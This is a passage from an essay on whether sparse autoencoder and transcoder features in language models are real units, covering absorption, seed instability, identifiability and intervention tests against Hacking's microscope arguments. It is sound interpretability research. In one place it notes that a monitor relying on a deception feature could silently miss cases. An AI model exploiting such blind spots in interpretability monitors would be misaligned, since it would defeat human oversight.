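Chanin and colleagues found this hole in a Gemma Scope SAE. One feature identified words starting with S fairly well, scoring 0.81 on a scale where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms, but it was inactive on "short". The feature for the word "short" pointed only weakly in the starts-with-S direction, but it was about five times as strong, so it contributed about as much of that direction as the general feature normally would. Anyone relying on the general feature would wrongly conclude that the model had not represented the first letter of "short".

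Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and changing the size or sparsity did not remove it. They also showed mathematically that absorption lowers the loss whenever one concept occurs only together with a broader one. If a feature for deception had the same gap, a monitor that relied on it would miss some cases without any sign that it had.

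Leask and colleagues tested whether SAEs find what they call canonical units, a unique and complete set of parts that can't be divided further. They trained eight SAEs, with between 768 and 98,304 features, on the same layer of GPT-2, and moved individual features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the error fell, the feature added information that the smaller SAE lacked, and if it rose, the feature overlapped with those already there. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure", so the smallest dictionary was incomplete and not just coarser.

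To test whether features are indivisible, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature directions of an SAE with 49,152 features. The second SAE split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, space, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the original feature from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

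This is good evidence that people can interpret the parts, but weaker evidence that the model builds "Einstein" from them. The second SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the feature directions, and its design also favored sparse descriptions. Leask and colleagues said they were uncertain whether canonical units exist, and noted that they had studied only two models and no very large SAEs.

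### How many features are active

Developers also decide, directly or through λ, how many features are active on average for each token. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argued that allowing too few active features makes an SAE mix concepts together, so this choice is not the neutral trade-off between simplicity and accuracy that developers often assume.

Training can favor a dictionary that mixes concepts over the correct one, because mixing can lower the error. Suppose concept A has the direction (1, 0), concept B has the direction (0, 1), and three activations are equally common: A alone, B alone, and both together, which is (1, 1). If only one feature can be active at a time, the correct dictionary rebuilds the first two activations exactly but misses half of (1, 1), for a total squared error of 1. Now suppose the feature for B has the direction (0.6, 0.8), which includes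 some of A. The squared error is then 0.36 for B alone and 0.04 for both together, for a total of 0.40.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same effect on artificial data with 50 known concepts, of which 11 were present on average. An SAE with 11 active features recovered the concepts exactly. With only 5, every feature was a mixture of concepts, and the SAE had a lower squared error (2.73) than the correct dictionary under the same limit (4.88). They also proved that when the limit is too low, training moves away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there. Features can also mix concepts that rarely occur together, so a feature for French poetry might include a negative amount of Harry Potter.

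Nobody knows the correct number of active features per token in a real language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated it from two indirect signs: how much the feature directions overlap, and how well the features detect known properties in over 100 classification tasks. For Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, both suggested about 200, while many published SAEs have fewer than 100. But the overlap measure was better at ruling out numbers that were clearly too low than at finding the best one.

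The best number of active features may also depend on what someone wants to detect. In Gemma Scope's SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found the cleanest features for first letters at about 25 to 50 active features in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones. They cautioned against inferring an ideal number from this, and the two studies used different SAEs. Anthropic's researchers aimed for averages in the low hundreds for their CLTs because early trials suggested that this made attribution graphs easier to interpret. That was a sensible way to build a tool, but it means that the researchers' judgment of what looks interpretable helped determine the features.

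### What each design assumes about concepts

SAE designs differ mainly in how the encoder decides which features are active, and each method works only for concepts arranged in a certain way. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) identifies the arrangement that each of three common designs requires. With ReLU or JumpReLU, a feature is active when a weighted sum passes a threshold, so all the activations that switch it on lie on one side of a flat boundary. If a model represented temperature as a position along a line from cold to hot, no single feature of this kind could be active only for "lukewarm".

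TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each activation. This lets it separate concepts that point at different angles, but it uses the same number of features whether the concepts in an activation are simple or complicated.

Hindupur and colleagues tested the designs on artificial data and on activations from real models, and found that each missed concepts that violated its assumptions. They then built a new design without these two limits that found concepts the others had missed. They concluded that an SAE "determines what can be seen at all".

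The design of a CLT can affect the steps in an attribution graph as well as the features. *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an experiment with a toy model that computes simple logical functions in several known steps. The CLT replaced chains of several steps with sums of single steps. The case is small and artificial, but it shows that shortened paths in CLT graphs can come from the tool rather than the model.

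Other concepts besides character counts also break the assumption that each concept has a single direction. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) collected activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B for texts that differed mainly in one respect, such as a day, a colour, a temperature or an age. The activations lay along smooth curves and surfaces (manifolds), with similar meanings close together. Moving an activation between points on a curve changed the model's output smoothly, which suggests that the model uses the curve.

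A dictionary can cover a curve in more than one way. Suppose a model represents the time of day as a position on a circle. Two axes can locate any point, but a dictionary whose strengths cannot be negative would need four features, one for each end of each axis. Another dictionary might have twelve features spaced evenly around the circle, each covering two hours, with one active at a time. No point is then more than 15 degrees from the nearest feature, so the squared error is at most sin²(15°), or about 7 percent.

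If all times are equally common, shifting all twelve features by one hour would produce a different dictionary that is equally accurate on average. One dictionary would have a feature for one to three o'clock and the other a feature for two to four, but in both cases the boundaries would come from the dictionary, not the model.

Bhalla and colleagues found that actual SAEs tend to fall between these two solutions, dividing some parts of a curve more finely than necessary and covering others with several overlapping features. They argued that much of the apparent instability of SAEs could come from equally valid ways of dividing the same curve. They also developed a method that groups features by how often they are active together, which recovered the original shapes on artificial data. If this works reliably on language models, the stable unit may be the whole curve, which no single feature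 represents.

### Different seeds and different data

Training an SAE starts from random numbers, which a setting called the seed determines. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured how much the seed matters by training two SAEs that differed only in their seeds. Each had 32,768 features and was trained on the same layer of Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

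Paulo and Belrose then paired the features of the two SAEs so that the average cosine similarity between partners was as high as possible. Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner whether they compared encoder or decoder directions, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. By this test, the two SAEs shared 42 percent of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 percent. Even when they compared SAEs from nine seeds on Pythia, about 35 percent of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight.

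Many of the unshared features were interpretable. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the closest available match in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words. A single training run therefore misses interpretable features that another run would find.

Larger dictionaries and more active features reduced the overlap between seeds, while longer training increased it. SAEs with ReLU and the basic sparsity penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies had found that these ReLU SAEs shared more than 90 percent of their features on GPT-2. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the first Gemma Scope started from the same seed, so similarities between those SAEs do not show that the same features would appear with a different seed.

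The features that do recur seem to matter most. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each feature was to have a similar counterpart in an independently trained SAE. Across several models, layers and SAE designs, stable features accounted for most of the SAE's ability to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. Unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare details of spelling or wording.

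Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable features are not just noise. Two training runs can find the same plane in activation space but choose different pairs of directions in it as features, much as two surveyors can lay differently angled grids over the same field. More training data may not fix this. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares training budgets of 5 million to 500 million tokens and concludes that similar functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

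The features also depend on the training data. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained SAEs on five different collections of text and found that pairs of SAEs shared 26 to 59 percent of their features. They considered this high because principal component analysis, an older method for finding directions, mostly produced no shared features and never more than 15 percent. But in most cases, at least four in ten SAE features still depended on which texts the researchers used.

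### Dictionaries for untrained networks

Untrained networks, which exposed a weakness in probes, are also a useful test for SAEs. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. For each of 100 features sampled from each SAE, a language model wrote a description based on texts in which the feature was active, then used the description to judge whether the right tokens were highlighted in other texts.

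In the larger models, features from random networks scored almost as well as features from trained ones. In a control that gave a trained model fresh random numbers in place of every token, the scores were close to chance. As with probes, features from random networks probably score well because these networks still pass on information about the words they receive.

The features did differ in the range of tokens they responded to. In trained networks, this range was wider in later layers, which suggests more abstract concepts, while in random networks features stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues therefore concluded that a high average interpretability score does not show that a feature reflects something the model learned. They did not conclude that features from trained models are meaningless.

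In a complementary experiment described by Shi and colleagues, Korznikov and colleagues made the dictionary, rather than the model, nearly random. SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained SAEs on several standard tests. A feature that people find easy to describe may therefore depend little on what either the model or the SAE learned.

### When only one dictionary fits

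Under some conditions, mathematicians can prove that the data allow only one dictionary. A dictionary is then said to be identifiable. Such proofs need assumptions about the concepts, because activations alone are compatible with more than one account. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, give a small example. Suppose a model has only two possible activations, u and v, and each occurs half the time. There are at least two ways to explain this:

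- Concept a is present three quarters of the time and produces u in two thirds of those cases and v in the rest. Concept b is present the other quarter of the time and always produces v.
- Concepts c and d are each present half the time. Concept c always produces u, and concept d always produces v.

Both explanations predict exactly the same activations, so researchers could never tell from more activation data which is right. They differ in what they imply when a researcher observes v. Under one explanation, a and b are equally likely, while under the other, d is certain.

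Peng and colleagues made the strongest recent case that real dictionaries can be unique. They assumed that every activation is the sum of at most K concepts, that the concepts' directions are distinct enough to tell apart, and that every combination of K concepts occurs with freely varying strengths. Under these assumptions, they proved that no other dictionary can rebuild every activation exactly with fewer active features. Any smaller dictionary that rebuilds them exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many active features.

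The coloured shapes do not meet the last assumption, because their strengths are always 1. Suppose the model could also represent a vivid red with a faint triangle, such as 2 × red + 0.5 × triangle. In the dictionary of combinations, the red-triangle feature could supply 0.5 of each property. The remaining 1.5 of red could come only from features that also add a triangle or a square, so only the dictionary of properties could rebuild the activation. With this richer data, the choice between the dictionaries would no longer depend on the penalty alone.

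Peng and colleagues predicted from their theory that larger SAEs should keep the most common features of smaller ones and add rarer ones. They tested this with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70 percent of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 features had a match in every larger SAE they trained. Some broad features faded as the SAEs grew, as in feature splitting, and then returned in still larger ones. If the same happens in chatbots, many complaints about splitting may apply only to SAEs of intermediate size.

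These are the most favourable results for the idea that features are real units, but they come from embedding models, not from the internal layers of a chatbot. Peng and colleagues also point out that the proof shows what would follow if such basic concepts existed, not that they do exist.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) showed that even a fixed dictionary can leave the active features ambiguous. This happens with the coloured shapes if a picture can contain two of them. A red triangle with a blue square and a red square with a blue triangle both give red + triangle + blue + square. The dictionary of combinations can therefore describe the activation as either pair, with the same number of active features at the same strengths.

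Nelson and colleagues then gave four conditions under which independent training runs should nearly agree. The reconstruction error must be small, the data must be dense enough, features that occur together must have distinct enough directions, and concepts must occur in varied enough combinations. They also changed the standard TopK design to better meet these conditions, which made it more stable and more accurate.

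Current language models and their dictionaries probably meet only some of these conditions. Nelson and colleagues reported that trained dictionaries roughly satisfy the condition about distinct directions. But the published dictionaries for Claude models have large reconstruction errors, and hierarchies of concepts violate the condition about varied combinations. For example, any two activations that share "short" also share "starts with S", so the data never isolate "short" from the broader concept. Peng and colleagues extended their theory to hierarchies, but it still assumes that each concept is a single direction, which does not fit the curves that Bhalla and colleagues found.

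Agreement between training runs would also not prove that the features belong to the model. Nelson and colleagues treat it only as a prerequisite for finding the true concepts. In the original example with coloured shapes, every seed could lead to the same four combinations and no feature for red, because every run would have the same penalty.

### Whether settings make an instrument less neutral

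Every instrument has settings, as defenders of the microscope comparison can reply, but a cell keeps its outline when the stain changes, and the features in a sparse dictionary are much less stable. If only 30 to 42 percent of cells were recognizable after a change of stain, biologists would not treat the cell as a unit of tissue. However, those percentages are for features in TopK SAEs under a strict definition of a match, and the features that fail to recur tend to have little effect individually. A fairer comparison might be a map whose main roads stay the same in every edition while most of its footpaths move.

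Biologists showed that the mesosome was an artifact by varying how they prepared their samples. Interpretability researchers can run a similar check by training several dictionaries with different seeds, sizes and designs, and putting more trust in the features that keep appearing. Changing the design is especially important because dictionaries that share an assumption can also share an artifact. Most published attribution graphs come from a single dictionary, so readers cannot tell which of their features would reappear in others.

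### Invention, selection and discovery

People who call features "real" or "imposed" may mean different things. A dictionary might add structure that is not in the activations, select one of several real structures, or recover the units that the model uses. Evidence for one of these claims is often not evidence for the others.

Some features contain structure that comes from the dictionary rather than the model. The sparsity penalty creates the exception in a feature for "starts with S, except for 'short'", and too low a limit on active features could add a negative Harry Potter component to a French poetry feature. SAEs still reconstruct most of the variation in activations outside their training data, which they could not do if their directions had nothing to do with the model. Even the features found in random networks usually correspond to something real, the words in the text.

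The evidence best fits the view that a sparse dictionary selects one of several valid decompositions. In the example, red triangles and the colour red both occur, and a dictionary can describe the same activations with either. The same is true of different ways to divide a curve, different pairs of directions in a plane, and a broad concept and its narrower parts. Paulo and Belrose called an SAE's features a pragmatically useful way to divide up activations, rather than a universal list of the features a model uses. On this view, two researchers with different dictionaries can both be right about the same model, as long as neither claims to have the only correct list.

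Whether features are the model's own units is still an open question. Peng and colleagues offer some support for the idea, since a theory of basic concepts correctly predicted which features would persist. Bhalla and colleagues think the basic units are more likely to be curves and surfaces, and Cammarata's work suggests that ordinary neurons may be better candidates than researchers had assumed. Each proposal could be right about a different part of a model. To decide between them, researchers need to know what later layers respond to, and a dictionary that only rebuilds activations cannot show this.

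## Whether changing a feature shows that it belongs to the model

Researchers can test what later layers respond to by changing a feature inside the original model and seeing what the model does. Such changes often alter the model's answer as an attribution graph predicts, while changes to randomly chosen features almost never do. These results are the best evidence that features are more than artifacts of a dictionary. But they do not show that the model itself divides its computation into those features, and they test only part of the route in a graph.

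### Why biologists trust microscopes

The strongest defence of the microscope comparison draws on a question the philosopher Ian Hacking asked in a 1981 article, "Do We See Through a Microscope?". In *Microscopes*, a 1983 book chapter, Hacking argued that biologists' trust in the instrument doesn't depend on a theory of how it works. Few of them know enough optics to satisfy a physicist. When physicists changed their minds about how one type of microscope produced its pictures of molecules, people went on trusting the pictures.

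Hacking thought that trust in microscopes comes largely from practice. A biologist can push a fine glass needle into one part of a cell, inject fluid there, and watch it happen. Someone who can act on a structure in this way has a good reason to think it exists.

He also appealed to agreement between different instruments. An electron microscope shows small dots, called dense bodies, in blood platelets. Hacking's mentor, Richard Skaer, expected to prove that they were artifacts. Researchers placed slices of platelet on a metal grid with a letter in each square, then photographed the same squares with an electron microscope and a fluorescence microscope. The dots were in the same places, and Skaer knew within five minutes that he was wrong. The two instruments rely on almost entirely unrelated physics, so Hacking thought it would be a "preposterous coincidence" if both produced the same false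 dots.

The grid also provided a reply to van Fraassen's objection that nobody can compare a microscope's image with the tiny object itself. People know what the grid looks like because they made it. Its makers draw it at a large size, shrink the drawing photographically and deposit metal on the result, and every kind of microscope then shows the letters they drew.

Applied to features, the argument would run as follows:

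- Researchers can change a feature, and the model responds as expected.
- Methods that work on different principles find the same features.
- The tools give the right answer when researchers already know what is there.
- Therefore features probably belong to the model.

Hacking considered such reasons excellent but not conclusive, and he relied on all of them together. For features, the evidence for the premise about changing them is good, with some important gaps, but the evidence for the other two premises is much weaker.

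A needle also differs from a feature because it is separate from the microscope and would pierce the cell even if the microscope were broken. Researchers change a feature by adding or subtracting the direction that the dictionary learned, so the dictionary supplies both the picture and the tool. The test is still not circular, because the response comes from outside the dictionary. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that although the features are the transcoder's, researchers read the effect off the original model's output.

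### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model answered "Austin". A person would probably work this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. The model might have used a shortcut instead, such as a similar sentence memorized in training.

In the attribution graph, features for Dallas strengthen features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" strengthen features for saying the name of a capital. These combine with the Texas features to strengthen features for saying "Austin". The researchers concluded that the model did take the two steps, although it also used a shortcut.

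The researchers tested this by suppressing one group of features at a time. They chose the groups and labels before measuring any results. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the features for Texas and for saying "Austin", but left those for saying a capital largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the features for saying a capital but not those for Texas. When the features for saying a capital were themselves suppressed, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

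The most convincing test replaced Texas with another state inside the model. If the answer depends on a step through Texas, this should produce the other state's capital. The researchers ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" to find which features represented California. Then they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones on the original Dallas prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with other places, but some that were not US states needed a stronger intervention.

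A memorized link between Dallas and Austin could not explain this result. The California features also came from a different prompt, so the researchers had not picked them for their effect on this prompt.

Another experiment resembles Hacking's needle more closely, because its result depended on where the researchers made the change. In the poem about the rabbit, they suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green" that they had found in a separate poem. This changed the last word of the second line only when they did it at the line-break token before that line.

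### What the method guarantees

Some confirmations in these experiments are almost automatic. In the usual procedure, which Ameisen and colleagues call constrained patching, researchers choose a range of layers, change a feature's contribution to the MLP outputs in that range, and hold those outputs at the changed values. They also hold the attention patterns fixed. The MLP layers after that range then run as normal.

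Suppose feature A has a strength of 2 and its connection to feature B has a weight of 1.5. The arrow from A to B in the graph then has a value of 2 × 1.5 = 3. If researchers set A to zero, they remove exactly the vector that contributed the 3, so B's input falls by 3. This follows from the arithmetic, so it would happen even if A and B were arbitrary directions that play no part in the model's reasoning. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that such direct effects are "nearly forced to be confirmed".

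Changing a feature is informative when it tests for knock-on effects. Suppose a graph indicates that A strengthens B, B strengthens C, and C makes a word more likely. Suppressing A will weaken B almost regardless of how the model works, but whether C and the word respond depends on the model. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard effects on the model's output as the most important evidence. In the Dallas example, the change from "Austin" to "Sacramento" is not guaranteed, although the drop in the Texas features may partly be.

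An experiment in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* separated features' direct effects from their effects through other features. Given the text "Someone who handles financial records is", the largest of five Qwen-3 models correctly continued with "an" because its planned word was "accountant". Strengthening the features for the planned word made the right article much more likely on prompts where models had failed to choose "an". Those features might have promoted "an" directly, so the researchers repeated the change while freezing the model's other features. The effects were then much weaker, and strengthening the features harmed performance as often as it helped. The choice of article therefore depended on intermediate steps, as predicted from the graphs.

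### Pushing features past zero

To change the model's predictions meaningfully, Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative multiples of their original strength. One might expect that setting the Texas features to zero would be enough to remove Texas from the computation, because a feature with a strength of zero contributes nothing. When the researchers added features that had not been active on a prompt, they often used strengths well above the normal range.

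The researchers suspected that their features play the expected role but capture only part of it. Suppose the model represents Texas with a total strength of 10, of which the features capture 6 and the error nodes the other 4. Setting the features to zero leaves 4. To cancel this, the researchers would have to set the features to −4, about −0.67 times their original strength.

The strength needed also varies between groups of features. In the graph for the invented "National Digital Analytics Group", the group for saying an A in the second position contains a single feature, while the one for saying a D contains six. Reversing the sign of the A group had only a minor effect on the answer, but the researchers saw a clear effect when they set it to −5 times its original strength.

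A large change to a feature can also produce activations that the model would never produce on its own. The model's response may then show little about how it normally works, much as a biologist who bursts a cell with the needle learns little about the living cell.

Some results are also harder to explain than the best-known examples. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 to get 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had kept the tens digit and taken the last digit from 9 + 9 = 18. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, since 6 + 6 = 12, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warned readers not to take such patterns in the digits too seriously.

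They also described their validation as "very coarse". In principle, a graph predicts the effect of changing any feature at any layer, but they usually changed whole groups of features at once, tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect, and checked only whether the effects went in the right direction.

### How often the predictions hold

To test more of these predictions, Ameisen and colleagues removed every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and recorded how much the later features changed. The Spearman correlation between these changes and the influence that the graphs assigned to each pair of features was 0.72. A correlation of 1 would mean that the pairs ranked in the same order by predicted influence as by measured effect, and 0 would mean that the two rankings had no tendency to agree.

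A correlation of 0.72 is good evidence that graphs usually identify which connections matter. It is weaker evidence that they get the details right, because the calculation ignored whether effects were positive or negative. Some of the agreement is probably built in, since many of the pairs are directly connected.

A stricter test compares the original model with the local replacement model, the corrected copy that attribution graphs describe. The correction guarantees that the two match on an unchanged prompt, but not after someone changes their activations. The researchers made the same change to both models, then subtracted each model's activations in an unchanged run to get a vector of the change's effect. One layer after the change, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4.

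For example, the change might have moved the original model's activation by (1, 0) and the replacement's by (0.8, 0.6). These vectors point in broadly the same direction but are about 37 degrees apart. Their cosine similarity is 0.8, and the squared error is 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.4.

The discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. The directions of the effects diverged gradually, while their sizes could become completely wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspected that the sizes went wrong because the local replacement model, unlike the original, does not rescale its activations at each layer. Larger dictionaries reconstruct activations more accurately but were slightly worse at predicting directions, so lower reconstruction error does not necessarily make a replacement model work more like the original.

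The researchers noted that these results seem to conflict with the success of the swaps. But a swap only has to change the answer from one capital to another, so it can succeed if the model's state moves in roughly the right direction. The researchers concluded that their descriptions may be accurate at a very coarse level and leave substantial room for improvement.

### The same output by different steps

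Mechanistic faithfulness is the degree to which a replacement model reaches its outputs by the same steps as the original. Ameisen and colleagues measure it by changing both models and comparing how they respond, because models that work the same way should respond the same way. They point out that accurate reconstruction does not guarantee faithfulness, because even a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with no error on its training text could have learned a different function, which would give different results on unfamiliar text.

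According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), which credits the point to Chris Olah, a transcoder may predict a layer's output correctly by using shortcuts or memorized answers. Anthropic's researchers illustrated this with a toy model in a 2025 Transformer Circuits Thread update, which they called very preliminary.

The sparsity penalty can encourage features that reproduce a layer's output without computing it the way the layer does. Suppose a layer doubles each of two numbers, and the input (3, 2) is very common in the training data. Two features, one for each number, could produce the output (6, 4) in the same way as the layer. A single feature that responds to this input and writes (6, 4) would be just as accurate, with one active feature instead of two. But if the input changes to (4, 2), the layer's output becomes (8, 4), while the single feature can only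 produce multiples of (6, 4).

The update explored a possible remedy called Jacobian matching, which penalizes the transcoder during training when its output responds to small changes in the input differently from the original layer's output. In the example, it would penalize the single feature even if the training data never included (4, 2).

The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) may be unfaithful to a real language model on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", because its graph lacks the loop between Copenhagen and Denmark features that appears with single-layer transcoders. If the loop exists in the original model, suppressing the Denmark features halfway through the layers should weaken the Copenhagen features in later layers. The CLT would not predict this, because its Copenhagen features are all in the first layer, before the point of suppression.

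Nobody has shown that the original model contains the loop, since single-layer transcoders are approximations too. But there is reason to expect something like it. In many models, activations get larger from layer to layer, so a model has to keep strengthening a piece of information to stop newer information from overwhelming it. A CLT can combine this repetition into one feature, which reduces the risk that one missing feature breaks the chain but leaves out steps the model may take.

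*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* objects more generally that two mechanisms that always give the same output in tests will be rated equally faithful, even if parts of one correspond to nothing in the other. Changing internal activations is a harder test than comparing ordinary outputs, but it rules out only mechanisms that respond differently to the changes tried. Testing on unfamiliar inputs has the same limit. In a discussion below *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, one of the researchers noted that two models could multiply any numbers perfectly and still use different steps.

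In that post's toy experiment, the CLT shortened chains of steps that the researchers knew in advance. This resembles a failed test on Hacking's grid. An instrument that gives wrong results on a known object needs more checking before anyone relies on it for unknown ones.

### Comparisons with random features

Changing a feature can alter a model's answer just because the change disturbs the model. To rule this out, researchers can make equally large changes to features unrelated to the question. Birardi and Paulo (2026) did this for the Dallas example on a much larger scale in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, using the open model Gemma 2 2B.

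They wrote a program that groups a graph's features by how they respond to a few short prompts about the concepts involved. For each of the 2,450 ordered pairs of US states, they suppressed the features for one state's city, state or capital and strengthened those for the other's. As a control, they used the same number of features from the same layers, chosen at random from outside the relevant groups. The labelled features switched the answer to the intended capital in 72.8 percent of pairs, compared with 0.7 percent for the random features.

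People had already labelled the graph for Dallas, so Birardi and Paulo could compare their program's groups with human ones. They tried to redirect the answer for each of the other 49 states to Austin. The program's groups succeeded in 40 cases, the human groups in 38 and the random features in none. Features chosen only for their large influence in the graph succeeded in 6. Birardi and Paulo let attention change, so their method guaranteed fewer of the effects than the method in Anthropic's experiments did.

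These results make it very unlikely that the labels are arbitrary, but they are less conclusive about the model's intermediate steps. For each pair, the researchers tried seven combinations of city, state and capital features at various strengths, and counted a success if any of them worked. They also searched for the best result with random features, so the search does not explain the gap between the two. But strengthening features for saying "Sacramento" could produce that answer even if the model never uses a step through California. Anthropic's swap, which replaced only the state, is better evidence for the intermediate step.

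The method also worked less well on other questions. It redirected most answers about book authors, but fewer than half of those about company founders and painters.

In three of the four subject areas, the random features used as controls suppressed the original answer more than the labelled features did, but they did not make the model switch to any particular alternative. A drop in the probability of "Austin" is therefore weak evidence that researchers have found the right features, while a switch to "Sacramento" is strong evidence.

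### Why a successful swap does not identify the units

Even a perfect swap may not show which features are the model's own units. In the earlier example of coloured shapes, one dictionary has separate features for colours and shapes, and another has a feature for each combination. The model was built with directions only for the separate colours and shapes.

Suppose the model is processing a red triangle, and a researcher wants it to process a blue one. With the dictionary of properties, the researcher removes "red" and adds "blue", so the activation changes by blue − red. With the dictionary of combinations, the researcher removes "red triangle" and adds "blue triangle", each at the strength that rebuilds the activation exactly. The change is

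(blue + triangle) − (red + triangle) = blue − red

Both researchers have made the same change, so the model must respond in the same way. Each could report a successful intervention and a large advantage over random features, even though only one has a dictionary that matches the model's units.

The same applies to the swap between Texas and California. It shows that the California features together point in a direction that later layers use as information about California. It does not show whether the model has one unit for California, several narrower ones, or a position on a surface that represents many places. Hacking's needle has an advantage here because a cell wall resists it at a definite place, whereas researchers can move an activation in any direction without meeting resistance at the edge of a feature.

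### Whether unrelated methods agree

Hacking's argument from coincidence needs methods that do not share their assumptions, so agreement between two SAEs is not enough.

Some of the best evidence that different methods agree comes from arithmetic. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues studied individual neurons and found that language models add numbers by combining many rough rules, such as one for the approximate size of the answer. Ameisen and colleagues found similar rules with CLT features. Kantamneni and Tegmark started from the way models represent numbers and found repeating patterns, such as one for the last digit, that broadly fit these findings. But some important CLT features, including one for answers that begin with 95, don't fit the repeating patterns. Ameisen and colleagues also thought that some of their less important features might be artifacts.

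This agreement is about the general method of addition. The dense bodies were a more demanding test, because both microscopes showed the same dots in the same square of the grid. An equivalent test would apply several methods to one model and check whether they find the same direction at the same layer. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study*, an unsigned online assessment, lists two kinds of missing evidence: comparisons of SAE features with probes, and comparisons of SAE features with analyses of a model's weights.

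Even if an SAE and a probe find the same direction, it could represent real information about the text that plays no part in the model's answer. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* notes that a probe can find information that is in the model but that the model never uses.

Parameter decomposition is a more independent check because it divides up a model's weights instead of its activations. Bushnaq and colleagues also set a stricter standard of mechanistic faithfulness. Suppose two parts of a model push the output in opposite directions and cancel out. Removing both changes nothing, so a simple test would count both as unimportant, although removing either one alone would change the output. The researchers therefore required the output to stay about the same when any combination of supposedly unimportant parts was removed, and searched for the combinations that changed it most.

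Their decomposition of a small, four-layer model only partly passed this test. After 20 steps of searching for damaging combinations, the original and reduced models' predictions differed by a KL divergence of 0.83. After 160 steps it was 25, which means the predictions had almost nothing in common. Bushnaq and colleagues do not think a good decomposition has to survive every such attack. They also compared their parts with transcoder features on accuracy, interpretability and feature splitting, but two methods can score similarly on all three and still divide a model differently.

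Comparing features with neurons is the closest parallel to the check on the dense bodies, because neurons exist in the model before anyone trains a dictionary. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) concludes that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise", so there is a good case that those features belong to the model. But researchers needed a transcoder least for those features, since they could have read the neurons directly. In the same paper, replacement models built from neurons also matched the original model's predictions more closely than those built from transcoders, even though the transcoders' reconstruction errors were within the range of the neuron versions' errors.

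## What a diagnostic scan of a model would have to achieve

Unlike "AI microscope", the phrase "MRI for AI" implies that a tool can diagnose. A microscope is useful if biologists discover something with it. Doctors use an MRI scan to decide whether a patient has a disease, so they need to know how often the answer is wrong. Researchers have begun to measure error rates for tools for examining the inside of language models. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have done poorly in most of these tests, though some newer tools have done better.

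### How doctors come to trust a scan

Doctors can use MRI to diagnose torn knee cartilage because surgeons can check the diagnosis by putting a small camera into the joint. To test the scan, researchers choose patients who are already due for this examination, ask radiologists to read their scans beforehand, and compare the readings with what the surgeons find. The comparison gives the scan's sensitivity, which is the share of people with a tear whose scan shows it, and its specificity, which is the share of people without a tear whose scan is clear.

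The radiologists also have to agree with one another, and raw agreement can be misleading when a disease is rare. Suppose two radiologists read the same 100 scans, each marks 10 as abnormal, and they agree on 90. Chance alone would produce agreement on about 82, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Statisticians therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

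kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

In this example, both radiologists marked the same 5 scans as abnormal, and each marked 5 others that the other radiologist passed.

A diagnostic test doesn't need to produce a neutral or complete record. A home pregnancy test is a good test even though it shows only a coloured line and nothing of the embryo. A tool that imposes its own units on a model and misses most of the model's computation could also be a good test for a particular fault, as long as someone had measured its errors on models with and without that fault.

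### What an alarm would mean

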